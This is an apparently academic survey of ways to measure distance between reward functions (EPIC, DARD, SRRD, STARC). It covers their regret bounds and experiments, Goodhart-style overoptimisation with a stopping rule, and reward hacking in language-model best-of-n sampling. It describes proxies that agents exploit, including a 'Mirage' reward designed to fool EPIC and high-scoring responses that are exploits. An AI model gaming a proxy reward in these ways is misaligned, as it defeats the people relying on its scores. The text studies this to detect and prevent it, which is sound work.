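Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards bounds regret. If an agent follows the best policy for reward B when the true reward is A, it loses at most 16K‖R_A‖/(1−γ) times the EPIC distance in true return, where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of reward A. K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy, at any step, makes some move more often than the coverage distribution does. If the coverage distribution leaves out a move that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no bound.

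Because the distance doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, the bound applies even in untested environments, as long as the coverage includes the moves made there. But the multiplier is very large. With 10 states, 4 actions, a discount rate of 0.9 and uniform coverage, K is 400 if either policy makes some move with certainty, which makes the multiplier 64,000 times the size of the reward. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003. Because the bound is this loose and covers only optimal policies, the case for EPIC rests in practice on experiments.

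### How EPIC did in tests

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines of their own, ERC and NPEC. ERC correlates the episode returns under the two rewards. NPEC uses gradient descent to search for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that is closest to the other.

In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. One reward gives 1 near the centre and another is a shaped version of it, so the distance between them should be 0. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001, ERC 0.56 and NPEC 0.58. ERC failed because shaping changes the return by an amount that depends on the starting position, which was random. NPEC failed because its search didn't find the closest equivalent reward. For 25 comparisons, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and NPEC took more than 8 hours. Training agents on the rewards would have taken about 4 hours.

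The harder test used PointMaze, in which the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from data generated with the true one. They learned one by regression on the reward values, one from comparisons between trajectories, and two with versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and an agent together from demonstrations. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward on moves made by a random policy, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two. Then they trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in an unseen one with the wall moved, where policies trained in the original maze ran straight into it.

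| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
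| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the order is the same whichever policy supplied the moves. Under NPEC, the ratio of the state-only AIRL reward's distance to the comparison reward's fell from 96 on the random policy's moves to 2 on the expert's. The agents that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so checking only those agents would have missed the fault.

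Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to fool the method. It equals the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. The random policy seldom gets there and the expert never needs to, so Mirage scores better than any learned reward on transitions from either policy. An agent trained on Mirage fails, but the method detects the problem only on transitions from the mixture, which gets past the wall and then wanders.

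*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances for systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The distances were measured from the reference reward supplied with each benchmark. They were 0.2 to 0.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 on four simulated-body tasks, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. Rewards closer to the reference were not associated with higher benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08.

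This doesn't contradict the PointMaze result, where the good and bad rewards were ten times further apart. The rewards written by the models were all moderately close to the reference, and at that range other factors, such as how easy a reward is to learn from, may matter more than distance. The distances were also computed from the moves of a competent policy, the kind of coverage with which Mirage went undetected.

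### DARD: keep to moves that can happen

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so many of the moves that it averages over are impossible. For a household robot, they would include jumping from the kitchen to the attic in one step. A hand-written reward has a value for such a move, but a neural network trained on real behaviour has never seen one, and its output there is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, which changes the canonical form to

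C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′, according to a model of the environment. The Pearson distance is then computed as before. As a compromise, the last term pairs S′ with S″, which may not be reachable from S′. Using real successors of S′ would leave an uncancelled potential, and S″ is at least nearby.

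Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on Bouncing Balls, in which an agent steers to a goal between moving balls, and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They fitted the learned rewards to a shaped version of the true reward, then trained an agent on each learned reward. The distances below are measured from the true reward, using moves made by a random policy.

| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return |
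|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression, impossible moves included | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls | Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
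| Reacher | Regression, impossible moves included | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Training the regression model on impossible moves as well reduced its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls from 0.690 to 0.014, so those moves had caused the large distance. The effect was this large partly because Wulfe and colleagues gave the network inputs that they expected to cause errors on impossible moves. In Reacher, where they did not do this, EPIC still put the comparison reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, though the comparison reward produced a far worse agent. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the comparison reward were much closer together than the agents' returns of 82 and 33.

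DARD does badly where all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because subtracting the rewards of nearby moves then leaves mostly the network's errors. In PointMaze, where each step is tiny, the regression reward's distance from the true reward was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. With steps five times as long, the distances were 0.016 and 0.006.

DARD also depends on its model of the environment. A learned model gave nearly the same distances in most of the tests, but Wulfe and colleagues describe how one could fail. A model of traffic learned from ordinary driving might never predict a collision, so two rewards that disagree only about collisions could look identical unless the coverage data include collisions. Because DARD leaves out moves that can't happen now, it doesn't compare how two rewards treat moves that become possible after deployment, while EPIC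 is at least meant to.

### Comparing rewards from a few samples

Both methods assume that the reward can be looked up for any move the formula uses. Often the only data available is a log of an agent's moves and the rewards it received. On a 10-by-10 grid, there are at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but fewer than 400 of them are possible for an agent that moves one square at a time.

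Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how missing moves affect EPIC. They took eight states and a reward of 1 for every move, added random shaping, and calculated the canonical reward for one move 1,000 times. The result should always be 0, and it was when the sample included every move. With a third of the moves missing, the results had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77 percent missing, 7.36. The usual estimate divides by the number of moves in a full sample, so a missing move counts as a reward of zero and the shaping potentials no longer cancel.

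Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance or SRRD, uses this canonical form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′ in the sample, and S₂ those that follow s, leaving out states where the episode ends. S₃ contains every state that a sampled move starts from, and S₄ the states that follow them. The part of the formula that uses only these sets resembles EPIC's, but the four sets differ, so their potentials don't cancel. The last four terms remove these potentials using two more sets, S₅ (the states that follow S₁) and S₆ (those that follow S₂), whose own potentials cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs. All but the last two terms pair states with the states that follow them, and a log is likely to contain such pairs. If the sample contains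 every move, SRRD, DARD and EPIC have the same canonical form.

Nyanhongo and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the shaping that remains when moves are missing. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. Relative to the largest value the canonical reward could have, the remaining shaping is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. This support is weaker than it looks, because the remaining shaping itself has the same limit, 2M, for all three methods. The bounds differ only because SRRD has more terms, which raises the largest value its canonical reward could have. Nyanhongo and colleagues concede that the order of the methods in practice may differ from the order of the bounds.

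The experiments are more persuasive. They used sampled moves to estimate the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be 0, on 20-by-20 versions of a grid and of Bouncing Balls. SRRD approached 0 with fewer samples than DARD, which generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample always covered less than 10 percent of the combinations, and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation with no canonical form.

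They also used the distances to identify agents. For each reward computed from an agent's behaviour, a program found the nearest rewards from known agents and predicted the most common agent among them. Across seven settings (including StarCraft II and hospital records) and four kinds of reward, SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 cases. It was significantly better than EPIC in 22 cases and than DARD in 24.

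The margins were often small. On StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, SRRD identified the agent 76.5 percent of the time, against 69.5 for DARD, 67.4 for EPIC and 65.5 for plain correlation. On the hospital records, with one of the learned rewards, EPIC was slightly ahead, at 61.4 percent against 60.9. A distance scores well on this test if it tells agents apart, which it could do without indicating how much true return an agent would lose by optimising one reward in place of another.

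## Does a small distance guarantee a small loss?

A distance between a proxy and the true reward is most useful if it limits how much true return an agent can lose by training on the proxy. EPIC's bound on that loss is very loose and covers only optimal policies, and Wulfe and colleagues proved no bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to provide such a bound. The largest possible loss is small when the STARC distance is small and large when the distance is large.

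### Worst-case regret

Suppose an agent changes from policy π₁ to policy π₂, and the proxy approves, meaning that the proxy return doesn't fall. The regret is the true return lost in the change. Skalse and colleagues divide it by the range of true returns, so that the scale of the reward doesn't matter:

(J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)) / (max J₁ − min J₁), where J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁)

J₁ is the true return and J₂ the proxy return. The proxy approves a change of policy if the change does not lower J₂. The worst-case regret is the largest drop in J₁ that an approved change can cause, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest J₁ of any policy. It lies between 0 and 1. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it approves every change, including the one from the best policy to the worst, and its worst-case regret is 1.

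Hackability is about whether any approved change can do harm, and worst-case regret measures how much harm the worst one does. The agent in the earlier example chooses once among three options, A, B and C, with true returns of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy returns of 3, 0.5 and 0. If it switches from B to a gamble with a one-sixth chance of A and a five-sixths chance of C, its proxy return stays at 0.5 and its true return falls from 2 to 0.5. The loss is 1.5 out of a range of 3, so the regret is 0.5.

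The true return minus the proxy return is 0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, so it lies between 0 and 1.5 for any gamble over them. An approved change, which loses no proxy return, can therefore lose at most 1.5 of true return. Fully optimising the proxy does no damage here because it leads to A, which is also the best option under the true reward.

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards, the worst-case regret is at most U · d. It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, the worst-case regret is at least L · d, and any two trivial rewards are at distance 0. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

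Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A distance of 1 between any two different rewards is sound, since regret never exceeds 1, but it also puts a reward and its double at distance 1. A distance of 0 between all rewards is complete, but it stays 0 even when the regret is large.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. The replacement must be a linear function of the reward.
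2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. This removes differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the second step, the size can be the Euclidean length of the list of numbers, the sum of their absolute values, or the range of returns, max J − min J. The third step can use any standard distance. Since the first two steps remove exactly the changes that preserve the ranking of policies, two rewards are at distance 0 if and only if they rank all policies alike.

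EPIC and DARD also canonicalise, but they aim to remove only shaping. To remove redistribution as well, Skalse and colleagues use the value function V of a fixed policy. V(s) is the return that this policy collects from state s under the reward in question. The canonical form, which they call Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL, is

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next state, drawn from the environment's real transition probabilities. Any policy will do, such as one that acts uniformly at random, as long as it is the same for every reward.

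VAL removes redistribution because redistribution changes neither the expected reward for any action nor V. It removes shaping because shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s). The reward gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), −V(s) gains Φ(s), and γV(s′) loses γΦ(s′), so these changes cancel. VAL removes nothing else, because the canonical form is the original reward shaped with V as the potential and then averaged over next states. Two rewards with the same canonical form can therefore differ only by shaping and redistribution.

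In the two-state world, the random policy has a value of 1.25 from state 0 and 1.75 from state 1 under R. The table also includes the reward R′ and the version of R shaped with a potential of 1 at state 0 and −1 at state 1.

| Move | R | R, shaped | Canonical form of both | R′ | Canonical form of R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.625 | 0 | −1.125 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 | 2 | 1.125 |
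| 1 to 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.125 | 1 | −0.625 |
| Stay in 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.125 | 2 | 0.625 |

Each canonical reward is the change in return from taking that action once and then following the random policy, instead of following the random policy throughout. Under both R and R′, going to state 1 is better from either state, but the state where the choice matters more differs between them.

Skalse and colleagues add that V could come from a different environment, chosen so that V is easy to compute. That would still remove shaping, but not redistribution, because a redistribution that leaves values unchanged in one environment changes them in another.

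### Why STARC distances are sound

The proof is simplest if the second step divides by the range of returns and the third takes the largest gap, ε, between corresponding entries.

1. The agent collects one reward per step, so for any policy the returns under the two standardised rewards differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).
2. If an approved change doesn't lower the proxy return, it can lower the true return by at most twice that amount. At worst, the proxy undervalues the old policy by ε/(1−γ) and overvalues the new one by the same amount.
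3. Standardisation made the range of true returns equal to 1, so 2ε/(1−γ) is already a fraction of the range.

In this case U is 2/(1−γ). Other ways of measuring size and distance change the constant but not the conclusion, because in a finite environment any two of them differ by at most a constant factor.

Returns span 3.5 under both R and R′, and the canonical forms of the two rewards differ by 0.5 in every entry, so ε is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. With a discount rate of 0.5, U is 4, so the worst-case regret is at most 0.57. The actual worst-case regret is 0.5. If R is the true reward, the worst approved change starts from the policy whose visit counts lie halfway between "stay put" and "go to 1", and ends at "switch". Both policies have a return of 3 under R′, but the true return falls from 2.75 to 1, a drop of half the 3.5 span.

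The bound is much weaker for an agent that plans far ahead. At a discount rate of 0.99, U is 200, so the guarantee excludes nothing unless ε is below 0.005.

### The angle between projected rewards

Skalse and Abate show that projecting a reward onto the space of possible changes in visit counts, as in the proof of Theorem 1, is a valid canonicalisation. Normalising then leaves only the direction of each reward, so a STARC distance in effect measures the projected angle.

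The angle between the projected true reward a and the projected proxy b determines how fast an approved change can lower the true return. Let θ be this angle, and assume it is at most 90 degrees. A change at right angles to b leaves the proxy return unchanged. In the plane of a and b, one of the two directions at right angles to b lowers the true return by |a| sin θ per unit of length.

For the three options, θ is about 32 degrees, |a| is 2.16, and sin θ is 0.53. Changing from B to the gamble takes probability 1 away from B and moves one sixth of it to A and five sixths to C, so the change has length 1.31. Multiplying |a|, sin θ and this length gives the loss of 1.5 found above.

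The same reasoning proves that every STARC distance is complete. The angle θ between the projections of two standardised rewards is at least a fixed multiple of the distance between the rewards. The polytope of visit counts contains a small ball, as the proof of Theorem 1 required. Two opposite points on the ball's surface that tie under the proxy differ in true return by |a| sin θ times the ball's diameter. If θ is more than 90 degrees, the possible loss is larger still. So the worst-case regret can't be small if the distance is large.

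For calculations, Skalse and Abate scale each projected reward to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. This equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the projected rewards, so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for perpendicular ones and 1 for exact opposites. The three-option pair has a distance of 0.28.

Soundness and completeness together determine a distance to within constant factors. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, the worst-case regret is at least L₁ · d₁ and at most U₂ · d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Likewise, d₂ is at most U₁/L₂ times d₁. Such distances are called bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

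A small distance guarantees a small loss only up to a constant factor, which depends on the environment and may be large. Which of two proxies is closer to the true reward can depend on which STARC distance is used. Different STARC distances also give different values for the same pair of rewards. In the two-state world, the distance between R and R′ is 0.30 by projection (an angle of about 35 degrees) and 0.27 by VAL with the random policy.

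### Where EPIC and DARD fail

Because EPIC leaves redistribution in, it can treat opposite rewards as nearly identical and equivalent rewards as far apart.

Suppose an environment has two states, X and Y, two actions and a discount rate of 0.9. In X, one action is a gamble that leads to X or Y with equal probability. Every reward is 0 except the reward for the gamble. The table compares two pairs of rewards, with EPIC computed from uniform distributions.

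| Pair | First reward, landing in X / Y | Second reward, landing in X / Y | EPIC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 101 / −99 | 99 / −101 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Equivalent | 1 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.36 | 0 |

In the first pair, the gamble is worth 1 on average under one reward and −1 under the other, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. But the large numbers, which cancel out in expectation, dominate the correlation. Replacing 100 with 1,000 makes the EPIC distance about ten times smaller and leaves the regret at 1, so no constant U can work and EPIC isn't sound. The second pair, from the earlier example, consists of two rewards that rank policies the same way whatever the transition probabilities. The regret is 0 but the EPIC distance is positive, so EPIC isn't complete either.

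This doesn't contradict the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC. Their bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward, while Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the range of returns. In the first pair, the rewards are around 100 in size but the returns span less than 10, so the bound holds even if the agent loses that entire range. Comparing the loss to the range seems better, since losing 5 matters a great deal if only 6 was available.

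EPIC still has one advantage over STARC, because the constant in its bound is the same for every set of transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues extend this bound from optimal policies to all approved policy changes. STARC's guarantee is tighter but covers only one environment.

They first criticise DARD's formula. Its last term can't be split into separate functions of the current and next states, as a shaping term can, so a reward and its canonical form may rank policies differently. Canonicalising a second time can also change the result.

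They use an environment with three states to prove that DARD is not complete. The agent moves round a cycle whatever it does. Two rewards are both 0 for every possible move, but for impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy earns 0 under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

The example relies on computing the correlation over moves between all pairs of states, including impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues used moves that real policies had made, and on those moves both canonical rewards would be 0. Skalse and colleagues leave open whether DARD is sound, but the first pair in the table shows that it is not. DARD's formula doesn't cancel the 100 and −100 either, so increasing their size makes the DARD distance arbitrarily close to 0.

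### How well the distances track regret in tests

Skalse and colleagues combined different choices for the three steps and tested 223 measures, counting regret itself. They generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95. Each action could lead to about five states. Two random rewards are usually almost perpendicular, so to include some similar rewards, they moved from the first reward in each pair towards the second in 16 steps. This gave 49,152 comparisons.

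The table shows the correlation between distance and regret for each kind of canonicalisation. The middle column uses Euclidean length for both size and distance, as in EPIC and DARD. The last column gives the best correlation with any choice for the last two steps.

| Canonicalisation | Removes | Straight-line lengths | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | Shaping | 0.778 | 0.830 |
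| DARD | Shaping | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | Shaping | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL | Shaping and redistribution | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL is clearly ahead when every method uses straight-line lengths. When each method uses the length measure that works best for it, VAL comes a close second to the version that doesn't average over next states, which isn't a STARC distance. That version doesn't remove redistribution, but its best length measure weights each move by its probability, so impossible moves don't count and rare ones count little. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have much the same effect as removing redistribution.

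The better argument for VAL is its robustness. With normalisation, its correlation never fell below 0.707, while EPIC's fell to 0.052 for one choice. VAL also beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 cases where both used the same choices for the last two steps. Even so, correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 among distances that the theory treats as equivalent, which shows how much a constant factor can matter.

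The experiment measured a milder kind of regret than the worst case, although Skalse describes these results as correlations with worst-case regret in a later summary of the paper. For each pair, Skalse and colleagues found the best policy for each reward, calculated how much it lost under the other reward as a fraction of the range, and averaged the two losses. This average is 0 for the three-option pair, because A is best under both rewards, but the pair's worst-case regret is 0.5. A sound distance still gives an upper bound on the average, but completeness doesn't give a lower bound, so even a perfect measure of worst-case regret wouldn't correlate perfectly with the average.

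The random rewards probably also favoured VAL. They gave an independent value to every next state, so much of the difference between two rewards was redistribution. Hand-written rewards seldom assign values this way.

In a second test, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where the states are continuous and the distance has to be estimated from samples. They used a neural network to estimate the value function of a random policy. This time they did not halve the distance, so it runs from 0 to 2.

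| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | Small |
| Random | 1.38 | About 1.41 (perpendicular) |
| True reward multiplied by −1 | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to summing absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That would explain why the first distance is too large, but not why the last is too small. Noise in the two estimated rewards would explain both, because it weakens any correlation between them and so pulls every distance towards 1.41. Either way, a method that estimates a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards can rank candidate proxies but can't certify that any of them is safe.

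### What the guarantee requires

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. One can also compute the distances in continuous environments such as Reacher, but nobody has proved that a small distance guarantees a small loss there.

Every STARC distance also depends on the transition probabilities. VAL needs only samples of next states, not a formula for the probabilities, and these samples are available wherever reinforcement learning is. More seriously, the guarantee applies to a single environment. The two rewards from the slippery grid are at distance 0 there, but at distance 1 if the floor is not slippery. Skalse and colleagues advise using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used. That works if the designer can sample from that environment in advance.

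Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the computation VAL requires. It needs the value function of a policy under each reward, and in large environments this means training a neural network. They consider this somewhat contradictory, since the point of comparing rewards directly is to avoid training. They also describe VAL's correlation with regret as only marginally better than that of EPIC and DARD. The objection to the computation is only partly fair, because the policy is fixed, so nobody has to search for a good one, and the same recorded behaviour can be used for every reward. But the Reacher results suggest that errors in the value function can be large enough to obscure the distance.

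Worst-case regret may be limited more by its strictness than by any of this. It counts every policy change that does not lower the return under the proxy, however unlikely an agent is to make it. Training on the three-option proxy would normally move the agent towards A, but a distance of 0.28 does not indicate that the end result is harmless. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker notion of regret might allow more permissive distances. It would have to exclude some policy changes, and it is hard to know in advance which ones to exclude for an agent that stops training early.

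## How far can a proxy be optimised before the true return falls?

The worst change a proxy could approve doesn't show when training itself does harm. That requires following the agent's path as its proxy return rises. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. For a proxy reward, it predicts that the true return will rise for a while and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern with the polytope of visit counts and derive a rule for when to stop training.

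### Up to the edge, then along it

One model of training is steepest ascent, in which the visit counts always move in the permitted direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope every direction is permitted, so the counts move straight along the projected proxy. If the angle θ between the projected proxy and the projected true reward is below 90 degrees, the true return also rises, by |a| cos θ per unit of distance, where |a| is the length of the projected true reward.

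The path eventually meets a face of the polytope, where the count of some action is zero and can't go lower. The path then turns to follow the face, and the true return may fall in the new direction.

In the two-state world, let R be the true reward. The proxy gives 7 for each move from state 0 to state 1, −3 for each move back, and 0 for staying. The projected angle between the two rewards is about 60 degrees. Training starts from a policy that moves or stays with equal probability in both states.

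| Point on the path | Chance of leaving state 0 | Chance of leaving state 1 | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Path meets the edge | 100% | 50% | 3.8 | 2 |
| End ("switch") | 100% | 100% | 4 | 1 |

At first, the agent learns to leave state 0 while still tossing a coin in state 1, and both returns rise. Once it never stays in state 0, it can raise the proxy return only by leaving state 1 more often. Each departure loses 3 but lets the agent collect another 7 one step later, which is worth 3.5 after discounting. Under R, the agent is giving up the best reward available, and the true return ends below that of the coin-tossing policy.

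If the proxy penalised moving back by 4, the path would meet the same edge but turn the other way. It would end at "go to 1", which has the highest possible true return, 3.5. This change reduces the projected angle only from 60 degrees to 49.

The true return can fall along a face only if the projected angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. In the example, these angles are 60 and 5 degrees. Falls are therefore rarer when the two rewards are close. A large angle doesn't make a fall certain, because the true reward may lie on the other side of the proxy. For example, a reward of 1 for every move between the states is 48 degrees from the same proxy, but its return rises from 1 to 1.4 to 2.

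In larger environments the path meets many faces, and each turn brings a new risk. The risk also grows, because the proxy return never rises faster after a turn than before it. If it did, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would have been steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope has no dents, so that line was permitted and steepest ascent would have taken it. In the example, the proxy gain per unit of distance drops from 3 to 0.27 at the edge. (These distances use all four visit counts. Drawing the kite in the plane distorts them.)

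The shape of the polytope determines how small a reward error can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment with three states: a common state that gives no reward, an intermediate state that gives −1 per step, and a goal state that gives a large reward but sends the agent back to the common state for a long time. Because the agent can reach the goal only rarely, the polytope is very flat, and a slight change in the reward's direction moves the optimum to the worst corner. If the proxy gives a small reward in the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy can be to stay there forever, which has the lowest possible true return.

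They also show how reward learning can produce this error. Suppose people compare short pieces of behaviour and take into account what they expect to happen next. A learner that assumes they judge only the pieces will give the intermediate state a high reward, although it is valuable only as a way to reach the goal.

### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested the prediction in four kinds of small environment: grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip over, environments with random transitions, and trees. The environments with random transitions had up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the other into it in growing proportions to make ten proxies.

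They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength, in two ways. One reduced a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and the other made a Boltzmann-rational agent favour better actions more strongly. In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 resulting data points, the true return rose and then fell.

That figure depends on the mix of proxies, which ran from near copies of the true reward to rewards almost perpendicular to it. People's mistakes in writing rewards aren't random in this way, so the experiment doesn't give a rate for real projects. It does show that the pattern can occur without specially constructed examples.

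In a further set of random environments, the fall was larger when the projected angle was larger (a correlation of 0.29), and the peak came earlier for more distant proxies. The angle explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the size of the fall. This fits the geometry, since the fall also depends on the direction of the error and the position of the faces. Falls were slightly larger for agents that planned further ahead, and the number of states made no detectable difference.

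### A rule for stopping

Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but does know that its projected angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop at the first step where

(J₂(πᵢ₊₁) − J₂(πᵢ)) / |Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ| < sin(θ) · |b|

J₂ is the proxy return, F is the list of visit counts, and |b| is the length of the projected proxy. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement.

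In the proof, the true return falls only if the agent moves at more than 90° to the true reward. Because the true reward is within θ of the proxy, the angle between the movement and the true reward is at most θ plus the angle between the movement and the proxy. The true return therefore can't fall while the movement is within 90° − θ of the proxy, and the rule expresses this limit as a rate of gain in proxy return. Beyond the limit, some reward within θ of the proxy does lose return, so a designer who knows only θ can't rule out a fall.

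In the example, θ is 60 degrees and |b| is 3, so the threshold is about 2.6. The first stretch gains 3 per unit, which is above the threshold, and the second gains 0.27, which is below it. Training therefore stops at the edge, where the true return is 2.

The guarantee applies to any two successive policies, however the algorithm found them. If the gain per unit also shrinks steadily, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. An algorithm without this property may stop too early, but the true return still won't fall.

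The rule often stops training when it would have been better to continue. If the true reward in the example is 1 for every move between states, stopping at the edge gives a return of 1.4, while continuing to the end of the path would give 2. The rule still has to stop at the edge because that reward and R are both within 60 degrees of the proxy.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall. The table shows how much true return it gave up, for the Boltzmann-rational agent.

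| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Grid with random rewards | 31% | 22% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the rule suits cases where avoiding a fall in the true return is essential, which seems right. If a modest fall would be tolerable, giving up a third of the return to avoid it is not worthwhile.

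### Where the angle could come from

The rule requires an angle rather than the true reward itself, but that angle is also unknown. Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate it. For a proxy learned from data, the learning method and the amount of data may give a bound on the angle. If experts can judge the true reward at some expense, a sample of their judgements gives a direct estimate.

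Overestimating the angle between the proxy and the true reward only makes training stop too early, but underestimating it can make the result as bad as training without any stopping rule. In the two-state example, the movement along the edge is at about 85 degrees to the proxy. A designer who believed the angle between the two rewards was at most 5 degrees would let training run to the end, and the true return would fall to 1.

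Both ways of estimating the angle can underestimate it. A learner with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator's beliefs may infer a reward 90 degrees or more from the true one, and more data won't reveal the mistake. Direct estimates are noisy, as in the Reacher test of STARC, where two opposite rewards looked closer than they were.

Designers could also use the rule to decide when to improve their estimate of the true reward. Each time the rule would stop training, they would refine the estimate and continue with a smaller θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward, provided the estimates can be made as accurate as necessary.

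Another approach requires some true scores but not the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

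Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response's true reward equals its proxy score, except that every response scoring above 0.9 is an exploit with a true reward of 0. If we sample responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score, the average true reward is 0.41 with one sample, 0.49 with three, 0.29 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. The average proxy score rises throughout, from 0.5 to 0.95.

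Because there is only one turning point, a search can find it. Khalaf and colleagues do this with a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, the true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still improving, so a stopping rule needs evidence of quality beyond the proxy score.

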